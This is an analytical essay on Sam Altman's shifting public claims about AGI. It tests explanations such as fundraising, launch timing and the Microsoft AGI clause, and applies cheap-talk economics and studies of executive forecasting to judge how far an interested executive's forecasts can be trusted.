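| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| He uses "AGI" in different senses | Claims that fit together once we know which sense he means | Claims that conflict under every definition |
| He changed his mind as evidence came in | A shift that follows some result and then lasts | A reversal within days, with no news in between |
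| He raises expectations to attract money, staff and political support | Bold claims while OpenAI is seeking these things | Deflating statements in the middle of a funding round |
| He lowers expectations so that products won't disappoint | Warnings about a particular product, close to its launch | Grand promises at a launch, or warnings with no product near |
| Reporters and followers exaggerate, and he corrects them | Someone else's exaggeration, then a reply to it | A deflating statement that answers no rumour |

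The explanations can overlap. One post can both correct a rumour and protect a product due the following week, and someone can believe a claim and still profit from making it.

### The statements beside the money and the launches

OpenAI was raising money for much of this period. It was valued at $157 billion after a $6.6 billion round in early October 2024, a month before the Y Combinator interview (TheWrap, *OpenAI Valued at $300 Billion After Record-Setting Funding Round*). In January 2025, Reuters reported that SoftBank was in talks to lead a round of up to $40 billion, according to Pardesi's (2025) March article, *OpenAI close to finalizing $40 billion SoftBank-led funding, Bloomberg News reports*. OpenAI announced that round on 31 March. In mid-August, Fortune (2025) described negotiations for staff to sell about $6 billion of shares at a valuation of $500 billion. By the following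 spring, OpenAI had raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion (OpenAI, 2026).

| When | What Altman said | Money and contracts | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | People who expect AGI from GPT-4 will be disappointed | Press reports of a $10 billion Microsoft investment | GPT-4 two months away |
| September 2023 | Jokes that OpenAI has achieved AGI | Talks on a share sale at $80–90 billion | ChatGPT gains voice and vision |
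| January 2024 | AGI is fairly close and will change little | Early talks at $100 billion or more, weeks before | None close |
| 8 November 2024 | Names AGI when asked about 2025 | A month after the $157 billion round | None close |
| 4 December 2024 | AGI will come sooner and matter less | Strained relations with Microsoft | Teases launches the same day |
| 5 January 2025 | OpenAI knows how to build AGI | SoftBank talks, reported that month | o3-mini within four weeks |
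| 20 January 2025 | Cut expectations "100x" | Stargate announced within three days | Operator three days later |
| Early August 2025 | AGI is "not a super useful term" | Share sale at $500 billion | GPT-5 that week |
| 14 August 2025 | Investors are overexcited | Share sale at $500 billion | A week after GPT-5 |
| February 2026 | OpenAI has "basically" built AGI, in a spiritual sense | $852 billion round closes on 31 March | None close |
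| July and August 2026 | The singularity is here; AGI by the end of the year | Microsoft's AGI clause gone since April | GPT-6 Astra on 3 September |

OpenAI raises money and launches products so often that almost any date falls near an event that could have motivated a statement, as nearly every statement in the table does. About 60% of the days from the start of November 2024 to the end of August 2025 are within 30 days of at least one of seven events: the releases of Operator, o3-mini, deep research, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, the announcement of the SoftBank round, and Fortune's report on the share sale. Four of Altman's six best-known statements in that period were that close to an event, and we would expect three or four if he had picked six days at random to speak.

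Six statements are too few for a proper test, and someone else might choose different events. Adding OpenAI's December demonstration of o3 raises both the share of days and the number of statements that fall near an event. Still, the count gives no sign that he timed these statements to events.

Whether a statement raised or lowered expectations is more informative than its date. If money explained the alternation, Altman should have avoided lowering expectations while investors were deciding. Instead, he told people to cut their expectations in the same month that Reuters reported the SoftBank talks, and he called investors overexcited while his own staff were negotiating to sell shares to them. That sale would have paid current and former employees who had worked at OpenAI for at least two years, not the company, but OpenAI had an obvious interest in keeping them happy, and his warning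 can't have helped the sale.

A defender of the money explanation could reply that investors trust a modest chief executive more, which may well be true. But if both bold and modest claims attract money, nothing Altman could have said would count against the explanation.

There is better evidence that AGI helps OpenAI raise money, and it doesn't depend on coincidences. OpenAI titled its 2025 announcement of the $40 billion round *New funding to build towards AGI*. Altman told Garry Tan that the goal had also helped the company recruit. So AGI is part of what OpenAI offers investors and recruits, but nobody has shown that Altman made a particular claim on a particular day to win them over.

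The case for a political motive is similar. Two weeks before the inauguration, when OpenAI was about to announce Stargate with the new president, Altman said that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's term. It was a convenient thing to tell a new government. Political and financial support were also closely connected, since $18 billion of the SoftBank round would go towards Stargate, according to TheWrap. But on inauguration day Altman told his followers to expect much less, which fits poorly with an attempt to impress Washington.

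### What the word was worth under the Microsoft contract

OpenAI also had a direct financial interest in the meaning of "AGI". When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license it some "pre-AGI technologies". Willison explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI. Declaring AGI would therefore have let OpenAI withhold its most valuable system from Microsoft, its largest backer, or charge Microsoft again for it.

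The $100 billion profit test of 2023 made an early declaration of AGI harder. According to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*, the test applied in addition to a requirement that the system outperform people at most commercially valuable work. A source also told The Information that Microsoft would have access to any technology OpenAI developed by 2030. If so, an early declaration would have been worth less to OpenAI than the clause suggests.

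Even a doubtful right to declare AGI can be useful in a negotiation. According to Fortune (2025), people saw the right as possible leverage to end or change Microsoft's rights, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI might declare AGI prematurely. Heath called the clause an "escape hatch". OpenAI's position was stronger if AGI seemed close and the standard for it seemed low, and Altman's answer to the DealBook Summit question about Microsoft supported both impressions.

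By the summer of 2025, however, OpenAI needed Microsoft's approval to turn its business into a more conventional company. *OpenAI has an AGI problem* reports that it stood to lose as much as $10 billion if it didn't finish by the end of the year. This gave OpenAI a reason to reassure Microsoft that it wouldn't suddenly declare AGI. Altman called the term "not super useful" in August, and Windows Central's *OpenAI won't sever its ties with Microsoft, even after declaring AGI* dates the companies' non-binding memorandum to September.

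The contract can explain both why Altman played AGI up in 2024 and why he played it down in 2025, which makes it a suspiciously flexible explanation. It also isn't needed to explain his August remark, since he had complained about the term as early as November 2024.

The companies then changed the terms twice:

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides that AGI exists | OpenAI's board | OpenAI, if an expert panel agrees | The contract no longer asks |
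| Microsoft's rights to models and products | Lapse at AGI | Last until 2032, with or without AGI | Last until 2032, but not exclusively |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | AGI offered a way out | Continue until the panel verifies AGI | Continue until 2030, up to a cap |

OpenAI still had some incentive to declare AGI after October 2025. Verification of the claim would end Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods. But a declaration by OpenAI's board was no longer enough to bring about either change.

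The companies had to address AGI in their deal because the clause already existed, and handing the decision to a panel might be a sensible way to handle a term that neither trusts. That makes the deal less ironic than it seemed to The Decoder, which found it odd to build such a large deal around AGI when both chief executives had belittled the idea. Microsoft's Satya Nadella had called claiming an AGI milestone "nonsensical benchmark hacking" that February.

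If the contract had been the main reason for Altman's bold claims, they should have become rarer after the April 2026 change made it irrelevant whether OpenAI had AGI. They didn't. The singularity remark that Quiroz-Gutierrez covered came in July, and in August Altman forecast an internal AGI by the end of the year. The contract may still have influenced his wording at DealBook, but he didn't need it to make bold claims.

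The clause may even have restrained Altman. While it was in force, a serious declaration of AGI would have had legal consequences, and in February 2026 he took care to call his statement a spiritual one. OpenAI's president welcomed reporters to "the AGI era" only after the clause was no longer in force.

### Three earlier cases

Altman was already alternating before November 2024, and the earlier episodes are a useful check because nobody devised these explanations to fit them.

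In January 2023 the journalist Connie Loizos interviewed Altman for StrictlyVC, an events business for investors. When she mentioned a graphic on Twitter that compared GPT-3.5 with the coming GPT-4, he told her it was wrong. He said the rumours had been going on for about six months and that people were "begging to be disappointed, and they will be". He said they seemed to expect an actual AGI, which OpenAI didn't have. The clips in *GPT 4*, a video about hype, and the longer transcript in *OpenAI Sam Altman Interview* (2023) agree on these words.

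This fits two explanations very well. He was replying to other people's exaggerations, and he was lowering expectations of a product that OpenAI released two months later. It fits the money explanation badly because, according to ForkLog's *Media reports potential rise in OpenAI's valuation to $90 billion*, the press reported Microsoft's $10 billion investment that same month.

Altman also made grand claims in the interview. *Ask Me Anything*, an academic study of how ChatGPT acquired its reputation, quotes him as saying that AI's benefits could be "so unbelievably good that it's hard for me to even imagine" (Bareis, 2026). He was talking about what AI might eventually do for humanity, whereas the deflating remark was about the next model. The two remarks are compatible, but a listener who hears only one will take him for either a sceptic or a prophet. That June, Prakash (2023) reported in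 *Even OpenAI CEO Sam Altman thinks people are going a little too* that Altman had called AI "wildly overhyped in the short term", which again limits the criticism to the near future.

The Reddit joke of September 2023 is a less clear case. The Algorithmic Bridge's *AGI Has Been Achieved Internally* reports that an anonymous Twitter account called Jimmy Apples posted "AGI has been achieved internally" on 18 September, and that Altman repeated the sentence a week later in a comment on r/singularity, a Reddit forum for people who expect runaway AI progress. He soon edited the comment to say that he was "just memeing" and that, as DailyAI quoted him, real AGI "will not be announced with a Reddit comment".

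On 26 September 2023, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly exploring share sale on an up to $90B valuation* summarised a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI was talking to investors about a sale of employees' shares that would value the company at roughly triple its level earlier that year. A reader on the technology forum Slashdot sarcastically asked what the chances were that Altman would announce AGI just as the company sought a $90 billion valuation.

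Some overlap in timing was quite likely. OpenAI had also just announced that ChatGPT could see, hear and speak, so the joke came within days of a share sale, a launch and a rumour, and its timing fits three of the explanations. The details count against the money motive. OpenAI was reportedly telling investors that it expected $1 billion in revenue that year, which would have been more useful to buyers than a Reddit comment, and Altman wouldn't have withdrawn the comment if he had wanted people to believe it.

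The press did exaggerate. Samaa TV, a Pakistani broadcaster, wrote that Altman had "confidently stated" that AGI existed and called this a breakthrough, although its own article went on to quote his edit. But Altman wasn't just correcting other people's rumours in this case, because he chose to repeat the rumour to the audience most likely to believe it.

At a Bloomberg event in Davos during the World Economic Forum in January 2024, Altman said OpenAI could develop AGI in the "reasonably close-ish future" but that it would change the world and jobs "much less than we all think" (VentureBeat; CNBC Africa). Speaking alongside Nadella, he said the world would "freak out for two weeks" over AGI and then go back to normal (VentureBeat).

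No rumour prompted this, and OpenAI had no imminent launch. He wasn't lowering expectations for the next model either, since The Decoder reports that he promised "very impressive" new abilities in it. Less than four weeks earlier, *Sam Altman's OpenAI to be second-most valuable U.S. startup* (Tan, Ludlow and Ghaffary, 2023) had reported that OpenAI was in early talks to raise funds at a valuation of $100 billion or more. Lowering expectations would have been a strange way to raise that money.

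VentureBeat instead attributed Altman's new tone to changes on OpenAI's board, which had fired him two months before and then taken him back. Most of the directors who worried about the dangers of powerful AI had left. The site contrasted his tone with his February 2023 essay, which had warned that AI could do the world "grievous harm". However, that warning was about misaligned superintelligence and Altman was now talking about AGI, so his statements are compatible. He may also have changed his mind about speed. He later admitted that he had expected GPT-4 to upend the software industry quickly, and by Davos, ten months after its release, that had not happened.

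The interviewer, Zanny Minton Beddoes of The Economist, pressed both men on the Microsoft clause, saying their commercial terms would be "out the window" if the board decided OpenAI had reached AGI. Altman replied that the board would simply need "a time to sit down" and reconsider, and that he hoped to keep selling products. He seemed to want to calm his partner, not threaten him. Yet he made the same two claims here as at DealBook eleven months later, when people took them for a negotiating position.

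Altman's Davos remarks are useful mainly because he repeated them. He said in January 2024 that AGI would come soon and have mild effects, told Harry Stebbings something similar that November, and said it again in December. This consistency is evidence against the idea that his message changed with the news. He seems to have held a single opinion with two parts, and headlines varied in which part they featured.

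### Matching explanations to the later episodes

Other people's exaggeration best explains both the "AGI in 2025" story and the "100x" post, although Altman had helped make the rumours behind the post believable. Product management may have played a part in the post, since Operator's release was three days away. Altman is unlikely to have changed his mind, because no bad result from OpenAI's research came out in the fifteen days after he claimed to know how to build AGI.

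Concern about disappointing customers explains Altman's most specific warnings, which were about GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. But his Death Star post and his promise of an expert in anything raised expectations, so if he planned to keep them low, he didn't do so consistently.

Some of his changes of view are genuine and easy to recognise because he or OpenAI announced them. His admission in August 2026 about the speed of disruption is one example. The Decoder quotes another from March 2025, in which OpenAI said it had once thought of AGI as a single moment when its systems would suddenly become world-changing, but now saw the first AGI as "just one point along a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Someone who believes that has less reason to care about the date of AGI or the term itself.

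Altman has used the term "AGI" erratically. Siegler noticed that Altman wrote about superintelligence in his September 2024 essay "The Intelligence Age" without ever mentioning AGI, then returned to AGI in his next big essay on the subject, in February 2025. A change of definition is also the only good way to reconcile what he said in December 2025 and August 2026 about whether AGI had arrived. But such a change could reconcile almost any conflicting claims. Unless he says at the time which sense he means, a listener can't distinguish a shift in definition from a contradiction.

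None of the five explanations accounts for the bubble warning. It was about prices, so the definition of AGI is irrelevant, and it answered no rumour and protected no product. Altman said that investors as a whole were overexcited, which included his own. That weakens the cynical reading that he wanted to frighten investors away from tiny start-ups and leave more money and engineers for OpenAI. He may simply have believed the warning. He had been at dinner with ten reporters for some time, and the informal setting may have made him more candid.

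### The case against Altman as a promoter

Ed Zitron, a newsletter writer who was still predicting an AI crash in December 2026, made the harshest case in the summer of 2024. He argues in *Silicon Valley's False Prophet* that Altman has often promised things AI can't do and probably never will, and that reporters accept this "without any real pushback". His best example is Altman's wish to raise $7 trillion for chip factories, which Zitron thinks the press should have laughed at instead of discussing seriously. He also predicts that Altman will blame something else when the boom collapses.

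Zitron's complaint about the press holds up well, since several outlets later announced AGI in 2025 based on a few words. His forecasts have done worse. OpenAI had given the same figure of 100 million users twice, about six months apart, so he wrote that its growth was stalling. By the end of March 2025, the company claimed 500 million weekly users.

Another criticism focuses on OpenAI's business rather than on Altman himself. *AI Generated Business* (Merchant, 2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, describes a "hype-led business model" in which OpenAI markets AGI while shipping ordinary commercial software. This explains well why AGI is in the company's pitch at all. It doesn't explain why Altman also played AGI down, since a company that depends on the promise of AGI should want its chief executive to keep promising it.

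Bareis, the most systematic of the critics, studied the websites of six chatbots, statements by 17 prominent technology figures, and 86 New York Times articles published between November 2022 and August 2024. He defines hype as a social process that needs both promoters and an audience. He argues that the promoters are bullshitters rather than outright liars, using the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for people who don't care whether what they say is true.

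Altman's record only partly fits that description. The Death Star picture and the six-word story about the singularity fit it, because neither makes a claim that could be true or false. His warnings don't fit, because someone indifferent to the truth would have had little reason to deny, before the launch, that GPT-5 was AGI. Bareis's method is also limited here, because he interprets the language of texts, and close reading cannot establish what a speaker cares about.

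His findings about the newspaper are better supported, and they support Altman's defenders. He reports that the Times often ran clickbait headlines that took interview remarks out of context. He also found that the newspaper did more than the companies' chief executives to portray AI as a race or battle. Google's Sundar Pichai told the paper that he was sometimes concerned when people used the word "race".

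Altman's defenders can add that he was often right about the direction of AI, and that other people removed his hedges. In January 2025 alone, reporters changed "may" to "will" and dropped a "probably". Both points matter, and a critic who quotes the headlines as Altman's own words is being unfair.

But Altman wrote the jokes and teasers himself, and he told a live audience that GPT-5 was an expert in anything. By January 2025 he also had good reason to expect people to read too much into his posts. Sixteen months earlier, people had mistaken a Reddit comment for the announcement of AGI, and he had complained that they had "no chill". He then posted that the world was near the singularity, and two weeks later he asked his followers to "pls chill".

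## How much an interested executive's forecast can tell a listener

Altman gains when people expect a lot of OpenAI, but a listener can still learn something from a speaker with a stake in the answer. Economists call a message cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by sending it and nobody can check it at the time. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much cheap talk can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

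### Why only rough messages are credible

Suppose the truth is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. For an AI company, 0 might mean that it has no idea how to build AGI, and 1 that it has almost finished. Only the speaker knows the number. The listener wants to estimate it accurately, while the speaker wants the estimate to be higher than the truth by a fixed amount, b, which both of them know. Each loses the square of the difference between the listener's actual estimate and the estimate they wanted.

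Let b be 0.1. The speaker can't credibly report an exact number, because if the listener believed him, the speaker would want to add 0.1. If the listener subtracted 0.1 to correct for this, the speaker would add 0.2, and so on until the numbers carried no information.

Two rough messages, "low" and "high", can still inform the listener. Suppose the speaker says "low" when the truth is below some cutoff c and "high" when it is above. The listener's best estimate is the middle of the range, which is c/2 after "low" and (c + 1)/2 after "high". When the truth is exactly c, the speaker must find these two estimates equally good, so the estimate he wants, c + 0.1, must be halfway between them. The halfway point is (2c + 1)/4, which gives c = 0.3, so the listener should estimate 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high".

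The speaker has no reason to lie about which range the number is in. If the true number is 0.25, he wants the listener to estimate 0.35. The listener will estimate 0.15 if he says "low" and 0.65 if he says "high". He truthfully says "low" because 0.15 is only 0.2 away from the estimate he wants, while 0.65 is 0.3 away.

A third message can't be credible. Jiang (2025), whose lecture notes *Module 4* set out this example, shows that each range must be wider than the one below it by 4b, here 0.4. Even if the lowest range had no width at all, three ranges would need 0 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2, and there is only 1 to share out. The same rule gives the other cases:

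| Speaker's bias b | Most messages that can be credible | Ranges they stand for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3 | 0–0.13, 0.13–0.47, 0.47–1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0–0.1, 0.1–1 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 0–1, so the listener learns nothing |

These are upper limits because listeners may also ignore everything the speaker says. He then has no reason to choose his words carefully, so they are right to ignore him.

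When b is 0.1, listening helps considerably. Someone who hears nothing should guess 0.5, which gives an average squared error of about 0.083. The two messages reduce this to 0.031, a 63% drop. The listener's estimates are also correct on average, because 0.15 and 0.65 occur in proportions that average to 0.5.

The speaker's average loss is about 0.041 with the two messages, but would be only 0.01 if he could bind himself to tell the exact truth. He would therefore benefit if lying were heavily penalized, as long as listeners knew about the penalty.

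Nobody knows Altman's b, and it probably differs between topics. The example also assumes that he wants to be overestimated by a modest amount. An executive who always wants expectations to be as high as possible would say "high" whatever the truth, so listeners would learn nothing from the forecast.

### Bad news from an optimist

In the example, "low" places the truth within a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7. The statement against the speaker's interest is more precise because someone who wants people to overrate him will say "low" only when the number is very low.

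Listeners often don't know whether a speaker is biased. *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations* (Morgan and Stocken, 2003) studies investors who can't tell whether a financial analyst shares their interests. It finds that under certain conditions an honest analyst can credibly deliver bad news but never good news, because a biased analyst would also report good news. *Credibility and Cheap Talk of Securities Analysts* (Blanes i Vidal, 2003) reaches a similar result and tests it on a large database of earnings forecasts. Investors reacted more to bad news than to good, and the difference was larger when they had more reason to suspect the analyst of bias.

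Altman's August 2025 warning that investors were overexcited is his clearest statement against interest, because OpenAI's staff were then negotiating to sell shares. By this reasoning, it is better evidence of what he believed than his claim to know how to build AGI. But in the model, the speaker knows the truth. Altman knows a great deal about OpenAI's research but much less about what thousands of other companies will earn, so he could be sincere about a bubble and still be wrong.

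The argument also depends on whether the speaker benefits from high or low expectations. Shortly before a launch, a company may want people to expect too little, so that the product pleases them. If b is −0.1 instead of 0.1, "high" means above 0.7 and "low" covers everything else, so the best estimate after hearing "low" is 0.35 instead of 0.15. Altman's warnings about GPT-4 and GPT-5 before their releases are therefore weaker evidence than they would be from someone with nothing to sell at the time.

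### Forecasts that companies can beat

Public companies have a well-documented version of this incentive. Suppose analysts start a quarter by predicting that a company will earn $1.05 a share, while its managers expect $1.00. The managers hint that the forecast is too high, and the analysts lower it to $0.99. If the company then earns $1.00, it "beats expectations" by a cent, although it fell five cents short of the original forecast. Richardson, Teoh and Wysocki (2004), in *The Walk-down to Beatable Analyst Forecasts*, asked whether this happens more often when managers are about to sell their own shares.

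One study compared analysts' forecasts with actual earnings in 53,653 company quarters between 1984 and 2001, and examined directors' and officers' trades in their company's shares during the 20 trading days after each earnings announcement. When these insiders sold more shares than they bought, the company had met or beaten the last forecasts 66% of the time, compared with 54% in the other quarters. Where analysts' first forecasts were too high, their last forecasts were low enough for the company to meet in 27% of the quarters followed by net insider selling and 21% of the others.

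The differences are statistically significant but not large. Insiders were net sellers in about 66% of all the quarters. Someone who learned only that a company had met its last forecast should raise their estimate of the chance of net selling to about 70%, so a beatable target is very weak evidence that a particular manager is about to sell shares.

Richardson and colleagues couldn't observe what managers told analysts. They also found that companies with selling insiders were larger, more profitable and faster-growing, and such companies may surprise people more often anyway. The link between selling and beatable forecasts remained after they allowed for these differences. However, researchers who compared companies that narrowly met the forecast with those that narrowly missed it have not found that managers guide forecasts down more when they sell shares.

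The timing supports their account, though. Before the 1990s, analysts usually stayed too optimistic right up to the announcement. In the 1990s, the typical final forecast became too low. Companies were by then paying managers much more in stock options, and a 1991 rule change let insiders sell shares as soon as they exercised an option.

### Four audiences at once

Altman rarely speaks to only one group. Investors, customers, staff and regulators can all hear the same podcast, and they will act on it in different ways. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) showed that a second listener can make a speaker more or less honest.

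One of their examples is a firm that talks to the agencies that rate its bonds and to a trade union. It always wants the agencies to think profits are strong and the union to think they are weak, so neither would believe it in private. In public, it has to tell both the same story. To use invented numbers, a good rating might be worth $5 million to the firm when profits are strong and $2 million when they are weak, while modest wage demands might be worth $3 million when profits are strong and $4 million when they are weak. A strong firm then gains more by saying "strong" ($5 million against $3 million) and a weak one gains more by saying "weak" ($4 million against $2 million), so both audiences can believe the public statement.

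This works only because the firm's actual profits determine which audience it gains more from persuading. If a good rating were worth $5 million and modest wages $3 million whether profits were strong or weak, the firm would always claim strong profits, even with the union listening.

A second audience can also prevent an honest conversation. Farrell and Gibbons mention heads of state who could be frank with each other in private but would only posture in front of voters. An AI executive might likewise give officials a sober estimate in private that he wouldn't want investors to hear. But private talk isn't necessarily more honest, because he also has reason to impress officials who can grant permits or contracts.

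Their third example fits vague statements about AGI best. A boss knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants both to stay. If he tells them, the one passed over will leave, but if he says nothing, each may think the chance is good enough to wait for, so he prefers not to reveal his choice. "AGI will come sooner than most people think and matter much less" can work in the same way, since the first half can encourage investors and the second can reassure regulators. That doesn't prove Altman chose the words for this purpose, as he may simply believe both halves. But a speaker with several audiences has less reason than most to define terms like AGI.

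### Overconfidence without a motive

The speakers discussed so far knew the truth and slanted it, but executives also make large mistakes when they have nobody to persuade. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) draws on more than 13,300 forecasts of the S&P 500 share index's return over the next year, collected in 40 quarterly surveys of American finance executives, most of them chief financial officers, between June 2001 and March 2011. Each executive gave an expected return, a figure they thought the return had a one-in-ten chance of falling below, and a figure they thought it had a one-in-ten chance of exceeding.

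If the executives had judged their own uncertainty correctly, the market's return would have landed between the two figures 80% of the time, but it did so 36% of the time. Even from 2003 to 2006, the calmest stretch of the decade, the share was only 59%. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide and needed to be almost three times as wide, because the middle 80% of actual yearly returns since 1950 had covered 42.2 points.

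The market finished below the executives' ranges 30.5% of the time and above them 33.2% of the time, so they weren't simply too optimistic. Their central forecasts didn't predict returns either. Poor arithmetic doesn't seem to explain their overconfidence, because executives who did worse on a test question about compound growth were no more overconfident than the rest.

Finance chiefs also seem overconfident about their own companies' projects, though we might expect them to be more realistic about those than about the stock market. In a 2007 survey, 331 of them gave the same kind of range for the returns on their companies' investments. The ranges implied that those returns would vary by about 5%, whereas public companies' actual returns on invested capital had varied by 36.5%. The comparison is rough because Ben-David and colleagues never saw how the projects turned out. But the executives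 who gave the narrowest ranges for the market also tended to give the narrowest ranges for their own projects.

Usually only 5 to 8% of the people invited answered a survey, so those who did may not be typical. The researchers found no sign that overconfident executives were more likely to respond, and much of their sample came from larger companies, where overconfidence was milder.

### From public companies to OpenAI

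The study of beatable forecasts relies on conditions that OpenAI lacked when Altman made his claims. A public company has a number to meet on a set date every quarter, its share price moves within minutes, and insiders often sell just after the announcement. There was no set date on which anyone would score Altman's statements about AGI. The general lesson, that people lower expectations when they gain by beating them, should still apply to his launches, but the 66% and 54% figures don't measure how often he does it.

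The survey of finance chiefs carries over somewhat better. Only about a quarter of the respondents confirmed that they worked for public companies, so its results don't mainly reflect the pressures of a stock-market listing. Finance chiefs are not technology founders, but Ben-David and colleagues cite a Japanese study of chief executives in which the figure was again about 36%. They also describe a theory that suggests founders would do worse. In that theory, people who take big risks because they are overconfident tend to end up either at the top or out of a job, so we hear from those whose gambles paid off.

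AGI is also harder to forecast than a share index. The finance chiefs had decades of past returns to study and still gave ranges that were far too narrow, while nobody has earlier AGIs to study. This is a good reason to think that an AI executive is too certain of his date, but it doesn't show whether the date is too early or too late.

We can't correct Altman's forecasts by tripling his ranges, because he doesn't give any.

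### What an insider knows and can bring about

The case for listening to Altman is that he sees models months before outsiders do. Outsiders may be more impartial, but that doesn't help much if they are guessing. In the worked example, a listener who hears only "low" or "high" from the biased speaker is typically off by about 0.18, so an unbiased outsider whose estimates are typically off by 0.3 would be less useful.

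Heads of AI companies predicted 2025 and 2026 more accurately than superforecasters did, which suggests that their knowledge outweighed their bias over short periods. Their advantage should shrink the further ahead they forecast, for the same reasons that long forecasts are harder.

Altman can also make some of his predictions come true by choosing release dates and by putting hundreds of researchers to work on a goal. These forecasts are closer to plans, and we should trust them about as much as we trust the company to carry them out. He has less power over scientific discoveries, and even less over other companies' productivity.

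Investors' belief in a forecast can also change the outcome. Suppose a laboratory has a 40% chance of building AGI by a certain date with the money it has, and a 60% chance if investors double that sum. If the chief executive says "We will probably succeed", the claim is false at the time but becomes true if investors respond by doubling the money. On these numbers, he could reasonably defend the claim as honest leadership, and a sceptic could reasonably call it a sales pitch. His defence fails if the laboratory needs a new idea that more money wouldn't produce.

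### What a false forecast costs

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places cheap talk, in which lying carries no penalty, at one end of a continuum and claims that people can verify and speakers can't fake at the other. An executive's forecast falls somewhere between them, because a false one can bring lawsuits and damage his reputation.

In the United States, the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives public companies a "safe harbor" for forward-looking statements. Investors generally can't win damages over such a statement if the company labelled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the speaker knew it was false. Jiang gives this protection as a reason why companies may not lose much by lying in earnings forecasts.

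The safe harbor covers only companies that already file public reports, and it excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering. A company therefore can't rely on it when going public, which is when a bold forecast might raise the most money. The company can also be liable for a serious misstatement in its offering documents even if it didn't know the statement was false.

The Act's safe harbor did not cover Altman's claims because OpenAI was a private company, and the ban on securities fraud applies to private share sales too. But an investor who sued would normally have to prove that Altman knowingly or recklessly made a false statement, that it mattered to the decision to invest, and that it caused a loss. That would be very hard with an undated remark about an undefined event, and American courts often dismiss such claims because no reasonable investor relies on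 vague optimism. A forecast with a date and a clear test would be much easier to use against him, so a cautious executive has a legal reason to stay vague.

Reputation could discipline Altman more than the courts do. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) describes a model by Wojciech Olszewski in which some speakers always tell the truth and the others want to be mistaken for them. If that wish is strong enough, everyone reveals the whole truth. This result requires listeners who can sometimes catch a lie, and with claims about AGI they mostly can't. Altman admitted in January 2025 that he had once made up a date for AGI, and OpenAI still raised $40 billion that spring. By contrast, when he called GPT-5 an expert in anything, users were posting its mistakes within days.
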